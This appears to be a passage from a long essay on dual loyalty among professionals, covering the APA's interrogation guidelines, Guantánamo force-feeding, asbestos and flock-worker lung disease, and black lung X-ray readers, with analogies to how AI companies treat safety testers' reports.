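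Hoffman and colleagues concluded that Behnke and other APA officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the guidelines no stricter than the military's own. The APA officials mainly wanted to please the Pentagon, which employed many psychologists, paid for research and had trained some psychologists to prescribe drugs. They also wanted good publicity and more work for the profession. For three years afterwards, Behnke cleared the association's positions and public statements with Banks, and he helped to defeat resolutions that would have kept psychologists out of interrogations at Guantánamo. The investigators found no evidence that APA officials knew of the "enhanced interrogation" programme, but found that the officials strongly suspected abuse and avoided learning more. Like South Africa's medical council, the association protected members who faced complaints.

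The American Psychological Association (APA) depended on the Pentagon for jobs and grants, and it let people with a direct interest in the result choose the committee and write its key sentences. Nobody needed to bribe the APA, and some of the officials may have believed that psychologists made interrogations safer. Much of this could be familiar to a safety tester at an AI company.

The APA changed its policy slowly. In 2008 its members voted to keep psychologists out of places where detention violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or for human rights. In 2010 the association amended Standard 1.02 so that nobody could use it to justify violating human rights. After the Hoffman report, Nadine Kaslow, a former APA president, told Psychiatric News that she felt "genuinely apologetic" and that the association had not listened to its critics. In August 2015 the APA's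 governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. Larry James, an army psychologist who had served on the task force and at Guantánamo, cast the only vote against.

Within five months of the ban, the general in charge of the prison withdrew psychologists from a wide range of work with detainees, including some who provided mental health care. The Pentagon evidently did not want its psychologists to breach their association's policy, which suggests that a clear rule in 2005 might also have had an effect. The withdrawal deprived detainees of some mental health care, but in 2018 the council voted down a proposal to let military psychologists treat them again.

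### The military psychologists' defence

Banks, Dunivin and James dispute the Hoffman report, and they have some good arguments. Banks had opposed physical pressure long before the task force met. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he wrote to one of the first advisers at Guantánamo in October 2002 that physical pressure was more likely to stiffen resistance than to produce accurate information, and strongly recommended against it. After guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the army sent James to Iraq to help address the problem. If psychologists were there to stop abuse, barring them would have left detainees with less protection.

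They also argue that by June 2005 the military had already forbidden the worst methods, so a guideline that matched military policy would have been strict and the APA would have had no reason to add more. The Hoffman team disagreed, writing that the policy did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. A task force of the APA's own military division challenged the report on this kind of point. The Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* describes the division's doubts about the accuracy and completeness of the review, which cost almost $5 million. The investigators acknowledged that they had no power to compel witnesses and no security clearance. In *Independent Review Report*, Hoffman told the APA that he had made corrections to the report after its release.

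As for the contacts with Behnke, an association writing rules for military psychologists needs to ask them how they do their work. The task force also included civilians, who signed its report.

The idea that psychologists protected detainees rests on what the military calls behavioural drift, the tendency of people with power over prisoners to become harsher over time. American troops go through mock captivity to prepare for capture, and psychologists watch the instructors for signs of drift. Banks and Behnke said psychologists could do the same in real interrogations. But the Pentagon also asked psychologists to make interrogations effective. Hoffman and colleagues thought it naive or disingenuous to expect one person to do both, since everyone in a real interrogation may believe that lives depend on the answers. The task force did not limit psychologists to watching, as it could have if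 protection had been the only purpose.

The officers' best evidence concerns what military policy allowed in 2005 and what they personally intended. If they are right about the policy, the Hoffman report overstated how much abuse the guidelines left room for. That would not explain why APA officials cleared their statements with Banks, or why the civilians' attempts to define the limits failed. Who controlled the drafting matters more for dual loyalty, because even a humane employer may later change its policy, and a code written to match that policy may change with it.

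In 2017 the three officers, joined by Behnke and Newman, sued Hoffman, his firm and the APA for defamation. *Hoffman Report Defamation Suit Continues in Washington DC* (The Psychology Times, 2018) reports that they alleged false statements and reckless disregard for the truth. An Ohio judge found that he had no jurisdiction, so they filed again in Washington. The trial court there dismissed the officers' claims under a local law that lets judges end weak lawsuits over public criticism early and limits the evidence plaintiffs can gather. In 2023 three appeal judges sided with the officers, holding that the city council had no power to limit evidence-gathering in this way.

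In *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025), the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals disagreed and unanimously upheld the law that November, though it called the question close. The ruling concerned the council's powers, not the truth of the Hoffman report. The officers took the case to the US Supreme Court, and the dispute also continued in the local court. In June 2026 the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) backed requests by Hoffman, his firm and the APA for a rehearing, which implies that a later ruling had gone at least partly against them. The suit was by then almost nine years old, and no trial had tested whether the disputed passages were true.

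### Force-feeding in 2013

The staff who treated detainees kept their duties to patients under the 2006 instruction, but hunger strikes brought those duties into conflict with orders. The largest strike began in February 2013. Most of the 166 detainees had spent about eleven years in the prison without trial, and the government was still holding 86 men it had cleared for release. At the peak that summer, the military counted 106 men as hunger strikers and was feeding about 45 of them by tube. Often twice a day, guards strapped a man into a restraint chair and a nurse fed him liquid food through a tube passed through his nose into his stomach. In December the military stopped publishing the numbers.

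The World Medical Association considers force-feeding unethical. Its Declaration of Tokyo tells doctors not to feed a prisoner who refuses food if they and a second, independent doctor judge that he can weigh the consequences rationally. The Declaration of Malta, adopted in 1991 and tightened in 2006, covers hunger strikes in detail. It says a doctor should speak to the striker in private, make sure he is mentally competent and find out whether others are pressing him to fast. If he is competent and acting freely, she must respect his refusal. She may feed him artificially if he agrees, or if he loses competence without having refused in advance, but she may never feed him by force. The declaration also addresses dual loyalty by name, stating that a doctor employed by a prison has the same primary obligation to the patient as any other doctor.

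The military argued that it had a duty to keep its prisoners alive. A government controls almost everything that happens to the people it locks up, so it cannot easily treat a death in its custody as a private choice. Commanders also suspected that some detainees were pressing others to join the strike, in which case a refusal to eat might not be voluntary. American civilian prisons sometimes force-feed prisoners, and courts have often allowed it. President Obama, who wanted to close Guantánamo, said during the strike that he did not want these men to die. None of them starved to death. A doctor who follows the Declaration of Malta may have to watch a patient die when she could save him, which many decent people would find intolerable.

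The argument for force-feeding is strongest when a man is close to death or under pressure from others, and the declaration already addresses such pressure by asking the doctor to see him alone. The 2006 instruction required a medical judgement that treatment was needed to prevent death or serious harm, and then approval from the detention commander, who would have his own reasons to want a strike over. In July 2013 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that she had no jurisdiction to stop the feeding, but called it painful, humiliating and degrading.

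### The navy nurse

In July 2014 a navy nurse at Guantánamo told his superiors that he would no longer force-feed detainees. He was the first member of the medical staff publicly known to have refused during the hunger strike. The news came from one of the strikers, Abu Wa'el Dhiab, who told his lawyer by telephone. Dhiab said the nurse had carried out the feedings at first and then decided he could not continue. The navy never released the nurse's name.

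The small number of refusals in 2013 and 2014 may show little about what military medical staff thought of force-feeding, because the military may have already kept out many of those who objected. *Dual Loyalty Conflict* (Hills, 2015) quotes Marks as writing that some navy doctors had refused to force-feed years earlier, and that the Pentagon then began screening doctors for willingness to take part before sending them to Guantánamo, though this account is second-hand.

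The command gave the nurse other duties and then sent him back to the United States. The navy investigated him and decided against a court-martial, but began a process that could have ended in his discharge. He had served for 18 years, so a discharge could have cost him his pension. The American Nurses Association supported him publicly, and Physicians for Human Rights argued that he would not have been facing discharge if the military had had adequate ways to handle ethical objections. In May 2015 the navy dropped the case, and he kept his job.

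He fared better than many people who refuse an order, but he spent about ten months not knowing what would happen to him. He had a published rule that plainly covered what he was refusing to do and a professional association willing to defend him. Both protected him, and Tucker had neither in 1977. The detainees did not benefit directly, because other nurses continued the feedings.

### The Defense Health Board's advice and what followed

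In May 2011, two years before the big hunger strike, the Pentagon's health chief drafted a request for advice on how far medical staff could refuse to take part in procedures or operations. The department endorsed the request in January 2013. The Defense Health Board, a committee of outside experts and retired officers, responded in March 2015, while the nurse's case was still open, with *Ethical Guidelines and Practices for U.S. Military Medical Professionals*.

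The board recommended that commanders excuse health professionals from procedures that violate their profession's code, the standards of state medical boards or their core religious or moral beliefs. Excused staff should still do their share of hardship duty, so that nobody refuses a procedure just to avoid it. The board also said that staff whose main job is to care for American troops should not be excused from a military operation on ethical grounds, because the troops would then go without care. A surgeon who thinks a war is wrong, for example, would still have to treat the troops wounded in it. These limits are sensible and do not affect the nurse's case, because he objected to a procedure rather than a military operation.

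But excusing one person does not stop the procedure. The board advised the senior medical officer to find a qualified replacement for any professional who objected on grounds of personal belief, much as clerks at the Cape Town hospital took over turning away immigrants. If people could not agree on whether a procedure breached an ethical code, the board advised them to put both views to the commander, who would make the final decision on military readiness. None of the board's sixteen recommendations dealt with hunger strikes, although an appendix reprinted text from the Declaration of Malta.

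Some of the other recommendations could have done more for detainees. The board recommended that the Pentagon make the patient the first ethical obligation in all its policies and write a code of military medical ethics, which the Pentagon did not have. It also said that deployed staff should be able to contact an ethics expert outside their chain of command, and that health professionals should have some of the independence that military chaplains and lawyers have. This last recommendation was the closest the board came to proposing a structure to protect their independence.

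In 2016 Adil Shamoo, who had chaired the board's ethics subcommittee, complained in *U.S. Military Medical Ethics Guidelines in Limbo*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, that the Pentagon had still not adopted the recommendations. That year Rubenstein and colleagues argued in the essay *Advancing Medical Professionalism in US Military Detainee Treatment* that professional associations share responsibility for making sure military rules do not force their members to choose between ethics and serving their country. In 2017 the Pentagon issued its first department-wide instruction on medical ethics, and it later set up an ethics centre at its medical university. Both follow the board's ideas, but they are weaker than a right to contradict a commander.

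In September 2019 the Pentagon replaced the 2006 instruction with the Department of Defense's *Medical Program Support for Detainee Operations* (2019) and issued another for behavioral science support, so treating and advising remained separate. The second instruction requires consultants to uphold humane treatment and the Geneva Conventions. It also warns, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists' *Behavioral Drift* (2019) quotes, that drift "may occur very quickly without careful oversight mechanisms and training". The Pentagon thus kept the consultant's role four years after the APA barred its members from national security interrogations.

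Oversight remained mostly internal. By 2023 the Pentagon had a medical advisory committee for its detainee programme, but under its charter (Department of Defense, 2023) one of the department's own health officials chaired it, and it could only advise. Congress set a firmer limit on interrogation in 2015, when it restricted all government agencies to the methods in a published army manual. The restriction applies to everyone in the room, regardless of whether an adviser counts as a clinician.

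### Two ways around a code

A code of ethics restricts what people in certain roles may do. An employer can get around it by redefining the role, as the Pentagon did with its consultants, or by influencing what the code forbids, as military officials did with the APA's task force. Either method leaves professionals with a clear conscience and a document they can cite, so it can gain the cooperation of people who would refuse a direct order to do harm.

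An AI company might promise that its safety team can report freely, then give some of the same tests to a product team that the promise does not cover. A tester on the product team would need the same skills and would find the same dangers, but she would have no promise that she could report them freely. To prevent this, the promise would have to cover everyone who does the testing, whatever their job title, just as the United Nations' principles of medical ethics cover any professional relationship with a prisoner.

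The second route is harder to close, because most people who know enough to write a code for AI safety staff have worked for the companies it would restrain, and excluding them would produce rules that do not fit the work. The APA had the same difficulty but still had plenty of civilians to choose from. If it had picked its ten task force members in proportion to the nominations, about seven would have been civilians, and Banks would have needed to persuade several of them before his handwritten sentence went into the report.

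## Occupational physicians who found disease: Kenneth Smith and David Kern

Occupational physicians are doctors concerned with workers' health, and the employer often pays them. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a doctor at the asbestos company Johns-Manville, advised the company not to tell sick workers in Quebec what their X-rays showed. In 1997 David Kern, a hospital doctor in Rhode Island, described a new lung disease at a medical conference, although the textile company involved had threatened legal action and his hospital had told him not to. He lost his post. The companies needed only to control who received the findings, which Johns-Manville did for about thirty years. They did not need to redefine the doctor's role or influence a code of ethics, as the Pentagon did.

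### Asbestos disease as a company secret

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn, and manufacturers used it in insulation, roofing, brake linings and fireproof cloth. Its dust lodges in the lungs and, over 10 to 30 years, can cause asbestosis, a scarring that makes breathing steadily harder. Decades after exposure, it can also cause lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Johns-Manville dominated much of the American market and owned a huge mine in the town of Asbestos, Quebec.

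The company knew about asbestosis long before Smith's survey. In the lawsuit that led to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's ruling in *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986), it admitted that it knew by the early 1930s that the disease affected workers who breathed large amounts of asbestos dust in mines, mills and factories. Workers were making claims by 1933. That November a committee of the board authorised the company's president to settle them on whatever terms he chose, and the minutes of a December meeting with another asbestos firm record an endorsement of "our past policy of keeping this matter confidential". According to *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a podcast sponsored by a law firm, one settlement paid about $2,700 a worker on condition that the terms stayed secret and the workers' lawyer never filed another asbestos case.

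Johns-Manville also controlled research by contract. In *Coping with Insidious Injuries*, Calhoun and Hiller quote the agreement under which asbestos companies paid the Saranac Laboratories in New York State to study the mineral. The companies would decide whether and in what form to publish the results, and had to approve any manuscript first. This was a strict form of publication review, in which whoever pays for research can approve, delay or change what the researchers publish. The podcast reports that the laboratory's director died in 1946 with cancer findings unpublished, and that in January 1947 the companies agreed to delete "the reference to cancer and tumors". The podcast is a partisan source, but its account fits both the contract and Calhoun and Hiller's findings about industry studies from the 1950s. Those studies stressed that asbestosis did not cause cancer, which drew attention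 away from the evidence that asbestos did.

### Smith's advice about men who felt well

Smith joined Johns-Manville in 1944. He later testified that from the start he saw asbestosis "on a regular and frequent basis", and that he often recommended moving sick workers to jobs away from the dust. In 1949 he reported on a survey of workers in the town of Asbestos. By most accounts, 708 men were X-rayed and seven showed signs of early asbestosis. Some accounts add that he considered only a few of the other X-rays entirely normal. The seven men were still working and did not feel disabled. Nobody had told them the diagnosis, and Smith advised the company not to tell them.

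Smith argued that a man who felt well should be able to "live and work in peace" while the company continued to benefit from his experience, and that knowing he had asbestosis might itself make him ill. Once a man became disabled, Smith thought the company should tell him about the disease and submit a claim for compensation. He expected all the men to receive compensation eventually.

Many doctors of the period would have agreed with the first part of this. When the psychiatrist Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about nine in ten preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Asbestosis had no cure, so Smith may have sincerely believed he was sparing the men pointless worry.

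But the news, though worrying, would have been useful to a worker. Asbestosis depends on the dose, so a man who knew he had it could ask for a cleaner job, leave the industry or see another doctor. Smith must have understood this, since by his own account he kept recommending transfers to cleaner jobs. It is unclear why he did not insist on one for each of the seven men. He also counted the company's benefit as a reason for silence, which a doctor thinking only of his patient would not have done.

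Johns-Manville's workers in Quebec were already fighting the company over dust in 1949, the year Smith recommended silence for the sake of the men's peace of mind. The province's asbestos workers had known little about asbestosis until news of it reached them that January. In mid-February the workers at Johns-Manville's mine went on strike, and the dispute spread across the province and lasted almost five months. Van Horssen (2012), in *À faire un peu de poussière*, argues that dust and disease were among the strike's main causes, and that the company needed to suppress information about the danger to keep the industry alive. Other historians have mostly treated the strike as a turning point in Quebec politics.

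### The warning labels

Smith was Johns-Manville's medical director from 1952 to 1966, according to a court ruling on the legal site Leagle. Lawyers for asbestos victims deposed him in 1976 in a federal case in Pennsylvania. He testified under oath that he had recommended caution labels for the company's asbestos products in the early 1950s. The company did not add them, and as far as he could tell, this was a business decision. He said executives had to weigh the need for a warning against the sales they might lose by labeling a product hazardous.

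Johns-Manville began using warning labels in 1964, roughly a decade later. That year Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, published independent research that made the danger impossible to deny. James Fischer, the New Jersey plaintiff, bagged and ground asbestos between 1938 and 1945 without being warned of the danger, and fell ill in 1977. Labels in the early 1950s would have come too late for him, but could have helped people who started handling the company's products after they appeared.

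Smith had a reason to tell the story this way, since it blamed the executives. Calhoun and Hiller report that in 1956 the company's medical director, whom they do not name, urged an industry association to pay for cancer research that could "combat current derogatory literature". Smith held the post that year, so within a few years he seems to have asked for both a public warning and research to counter bad publicity. After the company rejected the labels, he does not appear to have gone to a union, a regulator or a medical journal, and he remained medical director for at least another decade.

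### Lawsuits and bankruptcy

It is hard to trace what happened to the seven men. In 1978, a congressional committee published estimates that asbestos would kill 40 percent of the four million American workers with heavy exposure. Many epidemiologists later thought such figures were too high, but nobody disputes that asbestos killed many workers.

In 1973 an appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers could be liable to users for failing to warn them. New lawsuits against Johns-Manville rose from 159 in 1976 to 792 in 1978. The company maintained that before 1964 the medical evidence had been too weak to require warnings. In 1977 a plaintiffs' lawyer discovered letters between asbestos executives. In one from 1935, Johns-Manville's general counsel agreed that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". In *Fischer*, the jury ordered the company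 to pay $240,000 in punitive damages, and the state's highest court upheld the award. Johns-Manville had already filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while it was still solvent and profitable.

A California case concerned the kind of silence Smith had recommended. Workers there normally could not sue an employer over an occupational disease because they were covered by a compensation scheme. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed a former Johns-Manville employee to sue for the extra harm he said he suffered because the company hid his disease from him. Concealing a diagnosis could therefore be a separate wrong from the exposure that caused the disease.

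Calhoun and Hiller doubt that lawsuits are a good way to prevent such injuries. A manager who expects to be sued has a reason to withhold information, because victims can use a frank warning as evidence. They would rather reward companies for disclosing dangers early and fully. Their worry about lawsuits is reasonable, but the letters and Smith's account of the labels became public because of a lawsuit.

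### A cluster of lung disease in Rhode Island

Microfibres employed about 170 people in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. The company cut nylon into very short fibres, called flock, and glued them to fabric to make upholstery. In 1994 a private doctor referred a worker with a puzzling lung complaint to David Kern, who taught at Brown University's medical school and ran the occupational health service at its affiliate in the town, Memorial Hospital. Kern visited the factory but did not find the cause.

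More than a year later, a second Microfibres worker came to Kern. Both men had interstitial lung disease, an inflammation and scarring of the tissue around the air sacs. Two cases of such a rare disease in so small a workforce suggested a cause in the factory. The company asked Kern for help. In February 1996, at his urging, it also wrote to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that investigates workplace hazards.

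To find more cases, Kern's team interviewed 165 current and former workers and gave those with symptoms progressively more thorough tests, up to a lung biopsy for some. By the end of 1996 he knew of eight cases, and investigators later found a ninth from 1985.

*HETA 96–0093–2685 Microfibres, Inc*, by the federal investigators Washko, Burkhart and Piacitelli, describes how the diagnosis changed. The doctors first suspected an allergic reaction to something the workers had inhaled. In October 1996 Microfibres hosted a two-day meeting at which Kern, the local pathologist and the NIOSH team compared the cases. They agreed that the workers had interstitial lung disease but found that the allergic form did not clearly fit. They also discussed the company's factory in Kingston, Ontario, where five workers had developed similar disease in 1990 and 1991. Investigators there had suspected mould in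 stored glue, but two more workers fell ill in 1995, after the company had thrown the mouldy glue away.

### The secrecy agreement

*Brown University protects company fires researcher*, from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), gives the fullest account of what came next. CAUT campaigned for Kern, so its account favours him. When Kern visited in 1994, the company asked him to sign an "Agreement of Secrecy and Confidentiality". It covered trade secrets, secret steps in the manufacturing process, and "the materials used and the products produced".

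Kern wanted to report the outbreak to the American Thoracic Society, an association of lung specialists, and showed Microfibres a draft. The company threatened legal action. He offered to delay publication and remove some material if the company cooperated fully with the investigation, but it refused. Accounts differ on whether Kern then ended the consultancy or the company dismissed his team.

Memorial Hospital demanded that Kern not submit the findings, because he had offended the company and had signed the agreement. He answered that the agreement had "little if any relevance" and should not keep doctors from their professional duties. He also pointed out that Microfibres gave money to the hospital and that several members of the owner's family belonged to the hospital's corporation. By most accounts, an associate dean at Brown also advised him he could not publish without the company's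 written approval.

Kern appealed to the dean of the medical school, who convened a committee. It concluded that his academic freedom had been violated, but that the company had merely wanted "to avoid bad publicity and to protect its economic position". The university said it had to take a "risk-averse stance" in such matters.

It is unclear whether publication would have broken the agreement. "The materials used" could include nylon, and then almost any useful paper about the disease would have been a breach. But the agreement was evidently meant to keep competitors from copying a manufacturing process, which a doctor can avoid revealing when describing lung disease. Kern had also signed it before anyone knew there was a cluster. The hospital sided with the company, and no court ever decided the question.

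Microfibres could have made a better argument about timing. In October 1996 the doctors had just abandoned their first diagnosis, and nobody had established the cause. A premature report might have frightened people and blamed the wrong substance, as happened with the mould theory in Canada. But conferences exist partly for unfinished work, and other factories also used flock. Without a report, a doctor with a single puzzling patient from one of those factories would have had little reason to suspect the job.

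### The presentation and the federal findings

Kern presented his findings in San Francisco on 21 May 1997. In its proceedings, the Thoracic Society condemned the use of lawsuits or funding cuts to stop scientists from communicating. Brown University (1997) said the same day that it fully supported his right to publish and promised clearer guidelines on research agreements for its hospital-based staff. Lois Monteiro (1997), an associate dean, went further in *An expression of support and praise for Dr. David Kern*, writing that he had a "moral and ethical responsibility" to publish. A week later, according to CAUT, the presidents of the hospital and the university wrote to tell Kern that his five-year contract would not be renewed when it ended in June 1999.

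In April 1998 Washko and colleagues concluded that flock dust was a health hazard. In one room they had measured 39.9 milligrams of fine dust per cubic metre of air, about eight times the federal limit for ordinary dust, and they thought even that limit was too lax for flock. Workers cleaned the rooms by blowing the flock about with compressed air, and had only disposable masks for protection. Those who did this cleaning or worked longer hours reported more symptoms. In early animal tests, the dust caused intense lung inflammation.

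The disease could easily have been missed. In the NIOSH survey, investigators took usable chest X-rays of 143 current employees and found no one with the small spots typical of dust disease. A company that relied on X-rays alone could have truthfully announced a clean result. Ordinary X-rays revealed abnormalities in only half of the diagnosed patients, while detailed CT scans did so in nearly all. Most of the cases were found because Kern had looked for them.

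Kern, Crausman and colleagues (1998) named the disease in *Flock worker's lung*, published in a leading medical journal. By January 1998 doctors knew of 20 cases at five flock factories in three American states and Canada. In June 1996 NIOSH had already warned the company and the union in Pawtucket about the dust, so publication probably mattered most to workers elsewhere.

### The defence of the company, the hospital and the university

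Microfibres behaved much better than Johns-Manville in some respects. It requested the federal investigation, scheduled medical tests during working hours and invited the union to meetings about the results. After Kern left, it hired another occupational physician and asked NIOSH how to screen its workers for the disease. Brown's committee considered this a good-faith effort, but Kern complained that the company had resisted his attempts to inform the workers and their union.

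CAUT's *Academic freedom questioned in the David Kern affair* prints a reply from Gordon Gee, who became Brown's president after the dispute. Gee wrote that Kern worked for an independent hospital and that Brown had not been party to any agreement with Microfibres. He did not fully accept that Kern had lost his contract because he published. The hospital had warned Kern that the occupational health service was not paying for itself, and had offered him another position at least once. Late in 1996, months before the conference, it told the medical school that it would close the service.

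That date weakens the claim that the hospital punished Kern for giving his talk. The hospital could still have retaliated against him for planning it, since by Gee's own account the consultancy had already ended and Kern's relations with the hospital were strained. The financial explanation is also hard to separate from the dispute, because Microfibres paid the hospital for Kern's work, and a service that depends on such fees loses income when its doctor offends a client. The hospital may have told the truth about the money and still have found it a convenient time to close the programme.

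Kern did not lose his income immediately. The hospital agreed, at the urging of Gee's predecessor, to support the service for the two years left on Kern's contract. It also offered to pay his salary for two years at another organisation that would continue the work, or to employ him until June 2000 if he did not move. According to Gee, another university offered him a full-time job, but he accepted only part-time work. The terms were generous given that the hospital wanted him to leave, but Pawtucket still lost the service that had found the disease.

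### Who controlled the findings

At Johns-Manville, Smith could keep the X-ray results from the men simply by deciding not to tell them. They did not have the films and had no reason to ask for them, and nobody had to threaten him. This kind of silence is hard to detect from outside because it causes no dispute. The most direct remedy is to give the result to the person it concerns. Since 1980, American regulations have given workers a right to see their medical records, and codes for occupational physicians now expect doctors to tell workers what they find. An AI tester who decides that a doubtful result is not worth passing on has much the same power as Smith, but there is no patient who could ask to see the file.

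A contract can stop even a researcher who wants to publish. The Saranac scientists had accepted the companies' veto before they began, so the sponsors could delete whatever they disliked. Microfibres had no such veto and tried to use a trade-secrets agreement instead. Vague wording helps an employer in this situation because few people will risk a lawsuit to find out what a clause covers. OpenAI later used more explicit exit agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it. The Physicians for Human Rights working group proposed contracts that put the duty to report above any secrecy clause, which would have spared Kern much of the argument. AI companies would have to word such an exception more carefully because some of their findings, unlike Kern's, could help a reader do harm.

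The threat of a lawsuit had more effect on Memorial Hospital than on Kern. The hospital could easily foresee a legal bill and the loss of a donor. Its silence would harm workers at other factories, who would probably never learn that a hospital in Pawtucket could have warned them. An institution that considers only its own legal risk will tend to choose silence, even if nobody there wants to harm workers.

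Kern had several advantages over Smith. His contract had two years left, a professional society gave him a platform, and his evidence didn't rest on his word alone, because the pathologist and the federal investigators had examined the same patients. NIOSH's involvement probably mattered most. It can investigate a factory only if the employer or the employees' representatives ask it to, but Microfibres had asked in February 1996, before the dispute began, and after that the company could not veto the conclusions. NIOSH sent its report to the union, the state health department and the federal safety regulator, and told Microfibres to post a copy for 30 days where the workers could read it.

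## How payment changes medical findings: X-ray readers in black lung claims

In compensation claims by American coal miners, doctors for the company and doctors for the miner read the same X-rays and fill in the same form. Comparing their readings gives some idea of how much an employer's money usually changes what doctors report, which the stories of Smith and Kern cannot show. Company-hired doctors find far less disease. Payment may change their judgment, or companies may hire doctors who already find little disease.

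### How a claim turns on an X-ray

Black lung, or coal workers' pneumoconiosis, is scarring of the lungs caused by coal dust. On an X-ray, the simple form appears as small spots and the complicated form as large masses. Miners with the complicated form qualify for compensation automatically, while other miners must show that black lung has totally disabled them.

Under a 1969 law, the coal company that employed a miner pays the miner's black lung benefits, which in 2013 ran from about $600 to $1,250 a month. *Day v. Johns Hopkins Health System Corporation* (Wilkinson, 2018), a federal appeals court ruling, describes the procedure. A Labor Department official first decides the claim. The case can then go to an administrative law judge, at whose hearing the miner and the company present evidence and cross-examine each other's experts. After that, it can go to a review board and the federal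 courts.

The clinic that examines the miner chooses the first X-ray reader. The miner picks the clinic from a list, and the Labor Department pays. The reader is a "B-reader", a doctor who has passed an exam in reading X-rays set by NIOSH, the federal institute that investigated Microfibres. The B-reader compares the film with standard films, grades how densely the small spots cover the lungs, and records any large mass. Each side can then hire its own B-readers to read the film again. A reading takes five to ten minutes and costs $60 to $750, according to Friedman, De and colleagues, in *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications* (2021). When the readers disagree, the judge decides whom to believe, often based on their credentials.

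### Paul Wheeler's readings

Paul Wheeler, a Harvard-trained radiologist with better credentials than most readers, led a small X-ray unit at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore that coal companies had used for 40 years. The Center for Public Integrity (2013), a non-profit news organisation working with ABC News, found that the university charged up to ten times what miners usually paid their own doctors. *For Top-Ranked Hospital, Tough Questions About Black Lung and Money* (Ross, Mosk and colleagues, 2013) reported that the companies had paid millions of dollars over the previous decade. The university said none of the money went directly to the doctors.

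The reporters built a database from thousands of judges' decisions. Since 2000, Wheeler had read more than 3,400 X-rays in more than 1,500 cases and had never found complicated black lung. Other doctors found it on the same X-rays in 390 of those cases. He found any stage of the disease in less than 4 percent of cases. Miners lost more than 800 cases in which another doctor had seen black lung on an X-ray and Wheeler had not.

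When doctors disagree about an X-ray, lung tissue can sometimes show who is right. In more than 280 of the cases where Wheeler gave a negative reading, the miner or his family submitted a biopsy or an autopsy. About half of these results were inconclusive or disputed. Three-quarters of the rest, more than 100 cases, showed black lung. This was not Wheeler's overall error rate, since families had more reason to submit results that helped them. But in 80 percent of the cases where tissue proved him wrong, other readers had seen the disease on X-ray, so most of these films were possible to read correctly.

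One of the miners was Steve Day, who had worked underground for more than 33 years. Over half a dozen doctors thought he had complicated black lung. Wheeler thought the masses in Day's lungs were probably tuberculosis or a similar disease. The company's lung specialist had originally diagnosed black lung but changed his mind after seeing Wheeler's readings. Day lost his claim in 2011. He died in July 2014, and the doctor who performed the autopsy found extensive black lung, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Breathless and Burdened*.

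Wheeler defended his record, arguing that an X-ray alone cannot prove black lung because tuberculosis and histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, can leave similar marks. He wanted miners to have biopsies, which he said would also help them get the right treatment. He believed dust controls had made complicated black lung rare, and he used strict criteria he had learned from Russell Morgan, a Hopkins radiologist who helped develop the B-reader exam.

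A doctor can reasonably mention other possible diagnoses. But the law did not require a biopsy, and NIOSH and the American Lung Association considered the procedure risky and rarely necessary. NIOSH studies had also found that black lung had become more common since the late 1990s. NIOSH intended readers to grade the spots on the form and then discuss their cause separately, but Wheeler graded the film negative whenever he thought another disease was more likely.

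During an interview, Wheeler suggested histoplasmosis for several of the government's standard example X-rays of pneumoconiosis. A doctor who called those films negative in the B-reader exam would very likely fail. Wheeler had passed the exam again that April, so he could apparently apply the official criteria when his certificate depended on it.

Johns Hopkins called Wheeler "an established radiologist in good standing in his field" and said that, to its knowledge, no medical or regulatory authority had ever challenged the unit's conclusions. Several judges had challenged them, one at length. According to WFPL, a Kentucky radio station, the university announced two days after the series appeared that it was suspending the programme. In 2014 the Labor Department told its staff to give Wheeler's opinions no credit unless someone produced persuasive evidence against the investigation's findings,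 and it encouraged miners to file again.

Day's family and another miner's family sued Wheeler and Johns Hopkins. In 2018 the appeals court ruled 2–1 against them because witnesses have absolute immunity from civil suits over their testimony. Judge Wilkinson wrote that the alleged conduct would be "morally reprehensible" if true, but that without immunity the losing side in any case could sue the other side's witnesses. A tribunal could still disqualify a dishonest expert, and a prosecutor could charge him with perjury.

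Wheeler may not have committed perjury, which requires a lie. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, found that even lawyers for miners and a leading black lung researcher thought he sincerely believed his readings. His sincerity probably made him more useful to the companies, since it is easier to discredit a liar under cross-examination than a distinguished professor who believes what he says.

### The 2021 study

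Wheeler could have been an exception, but Friedman and colleagues examined the whole system, using the X-ray readings that the parties submitted to the federal programme between 2000 and 2013. After removing incomplete records, they had 63,780 readings by 264 B-readers, covering 37,530 miners. To learn who usually hired each doctor, two researchers separately searched up to 20 court decisions for each one, and they mostly agreed.

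| Who hired the doctor in most cases | Readings | Negative for black lung | Complicated black lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 18,403 | 92.6% | 1.1% |
| Labor Department | 28,753 | 58.5% | 4.1% |
| Miner | 6,284 | 24.8% | 8.0% |

The remaining readings came from doctors with more mixed or unclear affiliations. Under a looser grouping, doctors who had ever worked for an employer read 84.8 percent of films as negative, compared with 51.3 percent for doctors who had ever worked for a miner. Some doctors were in both groups. Doctors who worked only for the Labor Department read 63.2 percent as negative.

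Doctors on both sides leaned towards their clients, but the companies had more of the extreme readers. About 50 doctors called at least 99 percent of their films negative, while 18 called at least 99 percent positive. Where readers disagreed about whether a miner had the disease at all, the companies' usual readers also submitted two to four times as many readings as the miners' usual readers, so a judge who counted opinions would have tended to side with the company.

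The study shows a strong association between the client and the reading, but it cannot show that working for a client changed anyone's mind, because lawyers choose their experts and can hold back readings they dislike. In 2016 the Labor Department ordered the parties to disclose all written medical evidence, but an opinion given only by phone creates no written evidence. Kim Adcock, a B-reader who worked for 26 law firms, told The Hospitalist that some clients wanted him to call before he wrote a positive report. He thought this made company-hired doctors look more negative than they were.

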